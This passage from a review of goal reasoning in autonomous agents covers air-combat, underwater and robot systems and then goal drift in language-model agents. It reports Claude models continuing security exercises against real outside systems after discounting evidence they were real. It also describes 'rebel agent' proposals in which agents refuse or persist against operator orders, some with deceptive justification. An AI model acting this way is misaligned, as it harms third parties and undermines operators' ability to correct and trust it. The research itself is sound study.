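Removing ARTUE's components one at a time also can't show whether each is the best way to do its job. Many of ARTUE's principles depend on facts that only the explanation component can infer, such as the presence of an unseen submarine. Without that component, those principles can never apply, so performance is bound to fall. McKenney and Ruml compare this to taking the carburettor out of a petrol engine. The engine stops, but fuel injection or an electric motor might still be better. To find out,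 researchers have to replace the component with a good alternative.

### The Tactical Battle Manager

Aha's group later built the Tactical Battle Manager (TBM), which controls simulated aircraft flying as wingmen to a human pilot. The aircraft fight at long range, so positions and timing matter more than quick manoeuvres, and the TBM has some time to deliberate. The TBM may need to act alone if the pilot is distracted or has left, and its initial information about the enemy may be wrong.

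The TBM's goals are matters of degree. Its designers gave it several desires, such as staying safe and disrupting the enemy's movements. Each desire is a function that turns the current sensor data into a number from 0 to 1, where a higher number means greater satisfaction. A goal is a list of preferred values, one for each desire:

g = ⟨pref₁, …, prefₘ⟩

Suppose an agent has two desires, safety and disruption. A cautious goal sets target values of 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for disruption, and an aggressive goal sets them at 0.5 and 0.9. The agent predicts that plan A will produce values of 0.6 and 0.9, and that plan B will produce 0.9 and 0.3. Assume that a plan loses points only for falling short of a target, and that safety counts double. Under the cautious goal, plan A loses 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and plan B loses nothing. Under the aggressive goal, plan A loses nothing and plan B loses 0.6. Changing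 the goal reverses the agent's choice of plan, even though its predictions stay the same. A goal of this kind works much like a temporary utility function, so it brings goal reasoning closer to the decision-theoretic alternative than a goal defined as a simple list of conditions would.

The agent checks continuously for seven types of discrepancy:

- an incoming missile
- a changed model
- a flanking enemy
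- a violated expectation
- a lack of ammunition
- low fuel
- an opportunistic target

Rules then determine whether the agent changes its goal. For some discrepancies, the agent first looks for another plan that would achieve its current goal and keeps the goal if it finds one. It can also change its goal when it has achieved the old one or when the pilot gives a command. The planner fills in templates written by air combat experts, predicts the outcome of each resulting plan, and selects the plan that best fits the goal.

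Aha reports tests between teams of four aircraft. The researchers generated 100 random starting arrangements and ran each one twice, with the teams swapping places, so that neither could benefit from a better position. A team won by destroying all four of the other team's aircraft within 20 minutes. This is a good measure for these tests because it doesn't depend on the agent's own desires.

One opponent was RIPR, an agent designed with the help of former fighter pilots. The others were versions of the TBM with simplified components, including a fully reduced version with all of these components simplified.

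| Opponent | TBM won | TBM lost | Neither team won |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIPR | 165 | 5 | 30 |
| Fully reduced TBM | 127 | 50 | 23 |

Aha also gives the results as percentages. The 3,200% improvement over RIPR is the TBM's wins minus its losses, divided by its losses: (165 − 5) / 5 = 32. It doesn't mean that the agent became 32 times more likely to win. By the same measure, the TBM improved on the reduced versions by 58% to 154%, and all of these differences were statistically significant.

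The two results in the table suggest that the simplified components explain only part of the TBM's lead over RIPR. The TBM won 33 times for every loss against RIPR, but only about 2.5 times for every loss against its own fully reduced version. If relative strength carries over from one opponent to another, the reduced version should beat RIPR about 13 times for every loss. Much of the lead would then come from abilities that both versions of the TBM share. A direct match between RIPR and the reduced version could test this.

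The study also had no baseline without goal reasoning. Even the simplified discrepancy detector could notice an incoming missile, for example. The TBM changed its goals about five times as often with the full detector as with the simplified one. Violated expectations caused the most changes, followed by opportunistic targets and flanking enemies. That opportunities ranked second supports the earlier point that an agent should look for more than threats. Testing a version that kept one goal but replanned after all seven types of discrepancy would show whether the additional wins came from changing goals or only from detecting more discrepancies.

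The TBM had another advantage in the test world because it predicted the outcomes of plans with AFSIM, the same simulator in which the teams fought. It still had to infer what the enemy would do, but its predictions about flight and sensors came from the software that determined what happened. Predictions about real aircraft would contain larger errors, so events would probably violate the agent's expectations more often.

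Fighter pilots also flew simulated missions with one to three TBM-controlled wingmen. They reported that the agent reduced their workload and helped them complete the missions. These reports are evidence that people can work with an agent that changes its goals, but they measure the pilots' impressions, not the quality of the agent's choices.

### The Iver2 underwater vehicle

The Chesapeake Bay trials tested goal reasoning on real hardware. In *Goal Reasoning for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Wilson, McMahon and colleagues (2018) adapted ARTUE for an Iver2, a low-cost, 19-kilogram underwater vehicle with a top speed of about 2 metres per second. In *Special issue on goal reasoning*, the editors wrote that they knew of no underwater vehicle that had run this approach before.

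The agent ran on its own single-core processor and sent existing control software instructions such as "travel to a point" or "survey a region". That software set the heading, speed and depth many times along the way and avoided collisions, so the goal reasoner never had to react within a fraction of a second.

The simulated surface vessel started in the middle of the survey region and waited there long enough to ensure that the surveying vehicle would meet it. It emitted engine noise in every trial but pings only in the hostile ones, where the right response was to retreat and resume the survey later.

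The agent responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials, in which the researchers randomly varied the vessel's behaviour and route. It also responded correctly in all six trials in the water, three with a hostile vessel and three with a neutral one. A perfect record in a few trials is consistent with a fairly high failure rate. If an agent fails with probability f in each trial, its chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives the highest failure rate that the results do not rule out with 95% confidence.

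| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 3 (in the water, hostile vessel) | 63% |
| 6 (all trials in the water) | 39% |
| 25 (simulated) | 11% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even these limits apply only to encounters like those in the trials. More runs of the same scenario would provide little evidence about a mission with two vessels or a broken sensor.

Simulating the pings also removed false pings, which may be the hardest part of the problem. Suppose that real sonar software reported a false ping in 10% of listening periods, the rate assumed earlier, and that the vehicle listened to each neutral vessel for five periods. It would receive at least one false ping in 41% of neutral encounters. If it retreated from every reported ping, its chance of responding correctly in all three neutral trials would be only about 21%.

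Calm water also made the trials easier. The vehicle's position estimate drifted little during the short missions, and the planner's wide ranges for expected values absorbed the remaining noise. The trials therefore showed that these ranges could prevent false alarms, but not whether they would also hide a real fault. The discrepancies that mattered were labels rather than numbers, so no numerical range could have hidden them.

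The agent ranked its goals by priorities written into its rules and always pursued the highest one. It did not estimate the probability that the vessel was hostile or compare the value of the survey with the risk of losing the vehicle, so the trials do not show how well choosing goals by estimated utility works at sea. No other agent attempted the same missions for comparison. Wilson and colleagues call their work preliminary. They planned to add real sensors, sources of interference, hardware faults, several vessels and more goals. They also planned to give the agent estimates of the time and energy each plan would use, which would be a first step towards choosing goals by their value.

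### Other robots and spacecraft

The RoboCup Logistics League is a contest in which teams of mobile robots carry materials between machines in a model factory. *Towards Using Promises for Multi-Agent Cooperation in Goal Reasoning* (Swoboda, Hofmann and colleagues, 2022) describes the CLIPS Executive, a goal reasoning system that robots have used in the league. The system follows the same goal lifecycle as GRIM, from formulation to dispatch. The paper argues that one plan for the whole contest would take too long to compute and would soon fail, so each robot works on smaller goals that it can plan for quickly.

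The robots also have to avoid getting in each other's way. Before starting a goal, a robot reserves whatever the goal requires, such as a particular machine. If another robot has already reserved the machine, the first one rejects its goal and may select a different one. If an action fails, the robot can retry it, change its plan or pursue another goal. Time limits reveal stuck actions.

Reservations prevent conflicts but do little to help robots cooperate. Swoboda and colleagues therefore let robots share promises, which are facts that one robot expects to make true at a certain time. Suppose a machine will finish its work at minute 5 and a second robot needs 2 minutes to reach it. Without a promise, that robot can't formulate the goal of emptying the machine until minute 5, so it arrives at minute 7. With a promise, it can leave at minute 3 and arrive at minute 5. But if the first robot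 breaks its promise, the second has made the trip for nothing. Swoboda and colleagues evaluated a prototype in a simplified logistics scenario, not in the contest itself.

A contest has the advantage that the agent's designers don't write the rules or control the other teams. However, the final score also reflects how well the robots drive, see and handle objects. To isolate the effect of goal reasoning, a team would have to play many matches with the same robots and two methods of choosing goals.

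Spacecraft have the longest record of choosing their own targets in real operation. From the mid-2000s, software on NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite could examine images for events such as volcanic eruptions and floods and schedule further observations without waiting for people on the ground. Since 2016, a program called AEGIS has selected rocks for the laser instrument on the Curiosity Mars rover. Scientists specify the properties they want, and AEGIS finds the best match in images taken after a drive. In 2017, its developers reported that it had chosen the most desired type of material more than 93% of the time on new terrain, compared with about 24% expected without intelligent targeting.

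AEGIS meets both of Aha's conditions for goal reasoning. The operators are often out of contact, and nobody can list in advance the rocks the rover will find. The results are also more persuasive than those of a staged trial, because nobody arranged the landscape. But AEGIS chooses only among targets of a kind the scientists have requested. It doesn't decide whether to abandon the day's drive or give up one scientific aim for another, so its success is much stronger evidence for goal selection within a narrow role than for open-ended goal change.

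### From simulation to the sea

Real sensors produce numbers, while most goal reasoners work with symbols such as "hostile vessel in range", so the software has to decide which numbers count as which symbol. Kondrakunta and colleagues, whose simulated vehicle searched for fish while remoras slowed it down, propose a three-layer system. The top layer reasons about goals, the bottom layer controls movement, and the middle layer is meant to translate between symbols and numbers while tracking uncertainty. By their 2021 paper, they had built only the top and bottom layers.

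Their agent can lose information when it translates resource estimates into symbols. It estimates the resources its goals require as a continuous quantity, then uses thresholds set by experts to convert the estimate into a category. If "enough" begins at 40 units of charge, the agent treats 41 units the same as 95 but treats 39 quite differently. A small measurement error near the threshold can therefore change the goal. The agent can avoid some of these errors by passing the number and its uncertainty to the goal reasoner along with the symbol.

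Simulators can hide these difficulties. The researchers' simulated region contains 1,000 stationary fish with acoustic tags, and the vehicle detects every tag within a fixed distance. At the real site, a marine sanctuary off the coast of Georgia, the detection range varies with the conditions. A real vehicle that detects fewer tags may have moved away from the fish, or the water may be carrying sound less well. An agent can score well in the simulator without learning to distinguish these causes, because the detection range there never changes. The team regularly sends real underwater gliders and robotic fish to sea, but in 2021 those vehicles ran only the lower-level control software, and the goal reasoner had run only in simulation.

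Limited computing power also matters more on a vehicle than in a laboratory. A vehicle that keeps moving at 2 metres per second travels 60 metres during 30 seconds of deliberation. The TBM reduces such delays by running its components in parallel, so a slow one doesn't hold up the others. Aha also mentions work published by Oxenham and Green in 2017 that uses goal-driven autonomy to manage the power consumed by an underwater vehicle's onboard processor during long missions. Their first tests used simple simulated scenarios.

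Some tests don't count the time an agent spends reasoning. *OceanPlan* (2024) describes a simulated underwater vehicle that uses a language model to turn a general command into a series of tasks. Without the language model, one mission took about three times as long and another about twice as long, averaged over ten runs. But these times exclude the language model's response time, which the vehicle would have to wait for at sea. The version without the language model also picked its search direction at random whenever the target was out of view, so a simple systematic search would have been a better baseline.

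People still supply most of the knowledge in these systems. For the Iver2, they described the vehicle's actions, the events that might occur and the rules for forming goals. The TBM needed expert-written plans and a list of discrepancies, and the robots in the logistics league need rules for each class of goal. T-ARTUE's training was meant to reduce this work. Until such methods are reliable, people must rewrite much of an agent's knowledge to move it to a new kind of mission, and success on one mission is weak evidence that the agent will succeed on the next.

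Results from different groups are also hard to combine because each group tends to write its own missions. For example, *GRAVITAS* (2019), a planning and goal reasoning framework for underwater vehicles, assumes a mission without time limits, while other planners for such vehicles focus on deadlines. A shared set of missions would allow direct comparisons, and keeping some events secret from designers until the test would make it harder to tailor an agent to them.

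## Goal change in agents built on language models

In an agent built on a language model, a program repeatedly sends the model a text, called the context, and carries out the action the model writes in reply, such as a web search or a purchase. The context begins with the system prompt, where the operator states the goal, and grows with every message, action and result until it fills the context window, the most text the model can take in at once.

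The function β takes the state and the current goal as separate inputs and returns a goal. A basic language-model agent computes only

next action ~ π(· | context)

The goal is a sentence somewhere in the context, and everything else there also influences the next action. Unless the designers add them, the agent has no list of candidate goals and no utilities. Its behaviour can therefore move from one goal to another without any step at which it decides to change. Each step of the goal-driven autonomy loop has a weaker counterpart:

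| Step | Basic language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Discrepancy detection | Stores no expectations, so it may pass over a surprise |
| Explanation | Writes an explanation that fits the text so far, including its own earlier conclusions |
| Goal formulation | May treat any text, such as an email, as a new goal |
| Goal management | Leaves old and new goals side by side in the context |

An agent built on a language model can abandon a goal it should keep or keep a goal it should drop. Correcting one error may worsen the other, so a good test measures both.

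### Drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time. Their agent manages a fictional firm's investments, and each step covers one quarter. The system prompt sets its goal, which is either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invests in. The available stocks force a choice between the two.

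One test lasted 30 steps and put the agent under pressure to abandon its goal. Emails and news articles argued for the competing goal but never ordered the agent to adopt it. The researchers calculated

drift through action = φ_baseline − φ_test

where φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in stocks that fit its goal, and a negative result counts as zero. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the drift is 0.2.

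When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit. In the profit version, the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. Some of this drift may not have been an error, because a manager can learn something about what the firm wants from unhappy stakeholders. A stronger prompt removed this justification by telling the agent to pursue only its stated goal and ignore the other, and it significantly reduced drift in every model.

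Another test required the agent to drop a goal. The prompt made low emissions the main goal but told the agent to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a certain value. The agent had to check the value, recognise that the profit phase was over, and switch without a reminder. It also had to sell its high-emission stocks. To measure drift through inaction, the researchers took the share of the final portfolio still in those stocks and subtracted the share in a baseline run. For example, a share of 30%, compared with 5% in the baseline run, would give a drift of 0.25.

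Longer profit phases led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and only slight drift through inaction. Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action. Agents tended to buy stocks that fit the new goal but keep ones that fit only the old goal.

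To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most drift scores fell sharply, so the distance between the goal and the decision was not the main cause. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's past replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that the agents were continuing the pattern of their earlier turns. Most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

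All four models are now obsolete. Arike and colleagues advised against using the test to compare later models because it was already too easy for the best of the four.

### Inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiments with newer models and a different score:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

Here A is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M is the money in stocks that don't, and T is the total budget. If A is $70, M is $30 and T is $100, drift is 0.3. An agent that invests nothing scores 0.5. The score depends on the current portfolio, so an agent that corrects itself can bring its score back to zero. The earlier score, which measured purchases, accumulated over the run, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable.

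In two of the tests, GPT-4o mini ran the simulation first and drifted. A newer model then took over for ten steps with the whole record in its context.

| Test | What the agent should do | Newer models that did so consistently |
|---|---|---|
| 30 steps of pressure | Keep its goal | All |
| Takeover of a run that drifted under pressure | Return to the original goal | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini |
| Takeover of a run that failed to switch after 32 steps | Return to the main goal and sell the old stocks | GPT-5.1 |
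| Reversal of the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps | Adopt the new goal | The GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning |

The newer models were therefore good at keeping a goal but less reliable at correcting a course that another agent had started. In the third test, most of them identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old stocks. So an agent's correct statement of its goal is weak evidence that it has finished switching to it.

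In the reversal test, the researchers edited the system prompt without announcing the change, so the context contained a new instruction at the top and a long record of the agent acting on the old one. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently continued with the old goal, as did Qwen3-235B.

Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room, where the agent was instructed to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged it to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered from inherited drift better there, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Drift here means departing from the instruction, which many people would prefer the agent to do in this case.

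The trading tests used about ten runs per condition and the emergency room five. These models, too, have since been superseded.

### Discounted evidence

An agent may also keep a goal because it misjudges its surroundings. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Of the three models studied closely, two discounted evidence that the systems were real and continued with the task, although one stopped when it recognised its mistake. The third, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

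The most detailed analysis concerns Claude Mythos 5. Investigators showed each result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about only 1% of them. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and hadn't addressed the question for the rest. The comparison isn't quite fair because the investigators asked the copies directly, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

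The explanation step of the loop failed. The model sometimes detected that something was odd but explained it as a realistic detail of the exercise. Like the survey vehicle that resets its estimate after every ping, it never accumulated the evidence.

When investigators replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed. It abandoned its original approach only after being told unambiguously that the target was real. Even then, it searched for a simulated way to continue in 22% of replays.

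A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came last in the context, but in only 40% when three turns of the model's own activity followed it. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". It resembles the pattern-matching that Arike and colleagues suspected, and it suggests that repeating important limits just before a decision works better than stating them once at the start.

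Mythos 5 has since been replaced. In a simulated reconstruction, it took seriously harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying those figures to real systems, because the newer models took harmful action only after correctly stating that the reconstruction was a simulation.

### Goals the user has withdrawn

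People often change a request while an agent is working on it. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted web-browsing agents partway through 165 tasks to add, correct or withdraw a requirement. When the change added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, while five other models completed between 23% and 44%. Most of the successes came within ten actions. Agents in the comparison runs never received the change, so the comparison shows that the interrupted agents used the new information, but not how much the interruption itself hurt performance.

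Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured that loss in *When Users Change Their Minds*. They turned tasks such as programming and database queries into conversations in which the user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. Each conversation ends with the same overall request as a version that states everything in one message. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, fully solved 58% to 64% of the tasks from the single message, but only 18% to 26% after the hardest conversations.

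The score was 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for a conversation with changes. A control conversation of the same length without changes averaged 0.734, so length alone doesn't explain the drop.

A withdrawn requirement can also keep affecting an agent through conclusions the agent drew from it. Suppose a user asks for a program in Python, the agent designs it around a Python library, and the user then switches to Java. Deleting the word "Python" leaves that design in place. Motamed and colleagues address this problem by making an agent withdraw beliefs that depended on a dropped intention.

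### Explicit goal stores

Designers can restore the missing parts of the goal-reasoning loop by keeping goals outside the language model. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) applies the belief-desire-intention design to these agents. The model may propose goals and draft plans, but explicit rules determine when the agent adopts a goal, what it monitors, and which events make it reconsider.

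Zhang and colleagues built such a store, called StateForge. After each user message, a tracker updates a list of current requirements and removes the withdrawn ones, along with any conclusions that relied on them. The list then goes into the context just before the user's latest message. In tests with one model, Qwen3.5-122B, StateForge raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. A perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549, still well below the 0.778 for a single message, so the old text still lowered scores even when the context also contained the correct goal. A plain recap that used as much computation matched StateForge within the margin of error. The benefit may therefore come from restating the goal late in the context rather than from the structure of the store.

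Other stores record more about each goal. *Use and Disuse* (2026) gives every intention a label, a reason, and conditions for success and failure. The agent keeps its intentions in a stack, with the broadest at the bottom, and returns to the one below when the top one ends. After a setback, the agent adds a recovery intention on top and keeps the original one, because a setback does not count as failure. A stack suits subgoals better than rival goals. A survey vehicle that put "retreat" on top of "survey" would resume the survey after retreating, without checking whether it was still worth finishing.

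*ElephantBroker* (2026) separates session goals from persistent ones, and logs when the agent creates, refines, completes or abandons a session goal. Engineers could use such a log to tell a deliberate change from drift.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) tests a store controlled by ordinary code. In one game, removing the store raised the measured rate at which the agent abandoned its plan from 0 to 1, but the agent without the store never saw the plan. The software worked out in the background what the full system would have planned and counted departures from it. The result therefore shows only that an agent doesn't follow a plan it was never given, not that it abandons its own goal. No version completed a level in 52 runs, so there is no evidence yet that the store improved performance.

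A goal can also disappear when the software summarises a long context to save space. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found that summaries can omit standing instructions because summarisation tends to keep whatever helps the task continue. Exempting about 47 tokens of text from summarisation stopped the resulting violations of those instructions in Chen's main tests.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) leaves the models doing the task unchanged and trains a separate agent to return them to the overall goal when they drift. Such a supervisor addresses drift but not the opposite error of keeping a goal that should change, and it could make that error worse by reversing a justified change.

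### Stopping rules

Sometimes an agent should stop and ask for help. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models an explicit option to quit, which raised average safety by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Adding rules that required the agent to quit when it lacked information or could not rule out harm raised safety by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The researchers attribute the difference to a "compulsion to act" that the option alone didn't overcome. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the 144 scenarios under the strict rules, but all of them were designed to be risky, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would quit ordinary work. The models, which included GPT-5, are also out of date.

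In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made tasks impossible by removing tools that every successful run had used. The instructions told the agents to judge feasibility first, but the best agent, GPT-5.5, still went ahead with 23.5% of the impossible tasks, and the worst went ahead with 73.9%. Separating the planner from the agent that carried out the plan reduced the average from 54.6% to 17.5%.

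*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should complete and one that it should decline. The agent must get both right to score on a pair. An agent that always declines would get a perfect score on a test made up only of impossible tasks, but here it scores zero, as does one that always acts. An agent that acts at random with probability p scores p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Some agents recognised the problem only after an irreversible step, such as cancelling a flight before checking whether another was available.

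A cost-benefit test would tell the agent to continue only while

P(success) × value of success > remaining cost

If success is worth $10 and the remaining work will cost $3, the agent should continue while its chance of success is above 30%. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can estimate some of these quantities. At each step of a recorded run, the model had to estimate the remaining cost as a range or declare the task impossible. All five models underestimated costs more often than they overestimated them. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged success feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used.

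Even so, a rule that stopped a run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose that half of 100 runs fail and each failure costs $1. Saving 64% of that $50 would save $32. If the rule also loses 4.2 successes, it pays only when a success is worth less than about $7.60. For more valuable tasks, the agent should require stronger evidence before it gives up.

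The newest models in these tests, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have successors, which may have different error rates. Liu and colleagues found that the ability to decline a task was largely independent of the ability to complete one, so designers can't assume that a more capable model will also be better at stopping when it should.

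## Keeping goal changes within the operator's intent

An agent that can replace its own goals may choose one its operator would have rejected. The survey vehicle might abandon a nearly finished survey because of a whale, or surface beside a hostile vessel to report it. Aha calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained" and wants guarantees that hold whether or not the agent is supervised. Such guarantees are hard to give because nobody can foresee every situation, which is also why the agent needs goal reasoning. Learning makes them harder still, because the agent may end the mission using a different model from the one its designers checked beforehand.

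### Simple limits

Floyd and colleagues' agent treats the operator's goals as hard, so no plan can leave them out. A plan may still pursue other goals the operator would dislike, especially if the agent has to guess at unstated preferences. A hard goal can also be too strict. If the survey vehicle must finish by 18:00 and has no time to retreat first, it has to stay near the hostile vessel, even though the operator probably wanted the survey only if the vehicle could survive it.

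A fixed list of permitted goals prevents the agent from adopting any other kind of goal, including a good one that nobody thought of, but the agent can still adopt a listed goal at the wrong time. If "retreat" is on the list, for example, the vehicle could retreat from every fishing boat. The operator can attach a condition to the goal, such as a probability above 0.1 that the vessel is hostile, but its reliability then depends on how accurately the agent estimates that probability.

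Requiring approval before a switch leaves the choice with the operator only while the vehicle is in contact. The designers therefore have to decide what the vehicle does when it gets no answer. If it keeps its current goal, it continues surveying under threat, but if it can switch anyway, the approval requirement doesn't restrict it when it is out of contact. A reasonable compromise is to set the default separately for each goal. The vehicle could retreat without an answer, because it can come back, but would need approval to abandon the mission.

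Invariant safety conditions apply whatever the goal is. For example, the survey vehicle might have to keep enough charge to reach the launch point. Such a condition limits the damage a bad goal can do, but it doesn't ensure that the goal is sensible. A vehicle that circled the launch point all day would satisfy it. The vehicle also has to act before the condition fails, because no safe action remains once the charge is too low.

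### Controllers built from a specification

Engineers can write such conditions in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time. A program can then synthesise a controller, which means constructing one that satisfies the conditions. In this logic, □ means "at every moment from now on" and ◇ means "at some moment from now on", so □◇ means "again and again, without end". A specification for the survey vehicle might be

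□◇ quiet → (□(ping → retreat) ∧ □◇ survey)

where → means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and "quiet" means that the sonar reports no ping. In words, if the sonar keeps returning to quiet, then the vehicle always retreats during a ping and keeps returning to the survey. The part before the main arrow is an assumption about the environment, and the part after it is what the controller guarantees.

If a hostile vessel pinged for ever, the assumption would be false. The vehicle would have to retreat for ever, so no controller could also make it survey. The controller would still satisfy the specification, because an "if … then" statement is logically true whenever its first part is false. The vehicle would at least keep retreating, since the pinging might still stop at any moment.

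Other broken assumptions have worse results. Suppose the specification also assumes that the vehicle never uses more than 1 unit of charge a minute, and the controller turns the vehicle for home when it is 10 minutes away with 10 units left. If a current raises consumption to 1.6 units a minute, the battery runs out after just over six minutes. Once the assumption fails, the specification no longer requires the controller to do anything, including retreat from a ping.

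The symbols also depend on the sensors. "Ping" stands for a report from the sonar software. At the error rates used earlier, the software misses a hostile vessel in one listening period out of ten, and during those periods the vehicle can survey beside the vessel without violating the specification.

Aha's group used synthesised controllers in the Situated Decision Process, a system that directs teams of robots after a natural disaster. The operator sends goals and constraints to a mission manager, which chooses a goal, plans for it and schedules the work. Other components then pass commands to the vehicles. Each vehicle's controller is a finite-state automaton, which has a fixed set of modes and rules for moving between them. Software synthesises the automaton from a temporal-logic specification. The automaton specifies the regions where each behaviour may run and checks conditions such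 as whether the vehicle has enough fuel to reach its goal. If a check fails, the vehicle switches to a contingency behaviour, such as landing or returning to base to refuel.

Aha notes that synthesis of this kind guarantees correct behaviour only if nothing violates the specification. The guarantee is also limited to how the vehicles pursue a goal, and doesn't cover whether the mission manager chose the right one. If the manager sends them to survey the airport when the survivors are elsewhere, the automata will still carry out the survey correctly. Synthesis also takes too long for large teams. GRIM, a version of the system, shortens synthesis by choosing each vehicle's mission first.

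### Checking goals and plans in a model

*GRAVITAS*, the framework for underwater vehicles, includes the choice of goals in the check. Its designers describe the vehicle's tasks, goals and resources in one model and give it to a model checker, a program that searches every state the model can reach. The model checker also produces the plans by searching for a reachable state where the goal holds. If it finds one, the actions that lead there are the plan.

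To verify a safety property, the designers check whether a condition c, such as "the vehicle's position differs from that of every obstacle", holds at every point in every possible run (written □c). They proved that their example model never produces a plan in which the vehicle hits an obstacle, runs out of battery, or surfaces within 3 units of a hostile vessel.

The checker can also detect conflicting goals. In one example, the vehicle must surface to report by satellite but must also avoid a hostile vessel nearby. The checker found no plan that did both until the designers added the task of moving away first. The model represents the operator's priorities as rewards, and designers can mark some locations as critical so that every plan must visit them regardless of the rewards.

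In a simulated mission with three survey areas, an unexpected current made the first area use 62% more energy than forecast. The system raised its estimate of future consumption, calculated that it lacked the energy for both remaining areas, and kept the one with the higher reward. Nobody reviewed the new plan, but it met the requirements that people had written into the model. The battery proof depends on the energy forecast. The original plan was safe according to a forecast that turned out to be far too low, and the vehicle could adapt because it had charge left.

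Exhaustive search is slow. The researchers timed the planner on the kind of small computer that their vehicle carries:

| Survey areas | Choosing which areas to visit and in what order (seconds) | Also choosing entry and exit points (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 40.26 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 290.70 |

The vehicle cruises at 5.4 kilometres an hour, so it would travel about 436 metres during the longest computation. The researchers therefore propose letting a faster, unverified planner suggest plans when time is short. The checker runs each suggestion through the verified model and rejects any that fail. This check is quick because it follows only one path. An accepted plan has the same verified properties but may not be the best one. The guarantee covers only the high-level plan, because nobody has verified the software that turns the plan into rudder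 and motor commands.

### When the agent should object

All these limits assume that the operator's instructions are sound, but the agent may know something the operator doesn't. Suppose the operator, who can't hear the ping, orders the vehicle to continue the survey. Aha and Coman (2017), in *The AI Rebellion*, argue that agents should sometimes resist such orders. They define a rebel agent as one that can object to or reject goals others assign it, or challenge how others behave. They use "rebellion" for everything from reluctance to refusal. They trace most such conflicts to a difference in information, and compare the agent to an engineer who refuses to continue a project until her supervisor delays the release to fix a dangerous flaw.

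The main objection is that operators can't rely on an agent that may refuse orders, particularly if a faulty sensor could cause the refusal. Aha and Coman accept that rebellion strains trust, but reply that trust can also rise afterwards, depending on the agent's reason and on how both sides behave. They expect the agent to explain itself and negotiate where possible. Their reply is plausible, but they offer no measurements. *AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) also discusses agents that justify their rebellion "either sincerely or deceptively". Deception would remove the main safeguard, because the operator needs the agent's real reason to decide whether to overrule it.

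Much of the disagreement disappears if objecting is kept separate from refusing. Suppose there is an even chance that the operator already knows the vessel is harmless. Using the earlier values for a vehicle that has heard one ping:

| Response to the order | Operator knows the vessel is harmless | Operator doesn't know about the ping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 60 | −4 | 28 |
| Refuse and retreat | 40 | 40 | 40 |
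| Report the ping and let the operator decide | 60 | 40 | 50 |

Reporting is best if the total loss from the delay and the danger of communicating is less than 10 and the operator chooses well once informed. Refusal makes sense mainly when the operator can't answer in time.

Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues (2018), in *The Ideal Rebellion*, tested a design in which the agent has the final say on whether to obey. An operator orders five simulated drones to spray invasive plants on a grid. A drone objects if the herbicide would also kill an endangered plant, gives its reason and suggests alternative goals where it can. If the operator overrules the objection, the drone may obey or persist.

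As the operator's probability of overruling rose from 0 to 1, the share of invasive plants removed rose by about 60 percentage points, and the share of endangered plants surviving fell by about as much. The drones' persistence had a smaller effect, about 20 points. Persistence improved the mission score when endangered plants counted double, lowered it when invasive plants did, and made no difference when both counted equally. A drone therefore needs the mission's priorities to judge whether persisting would help. The experiment doesn't test that judgement, because the operator and the drones both decided by weighted chance, without comparing the plants at stake.

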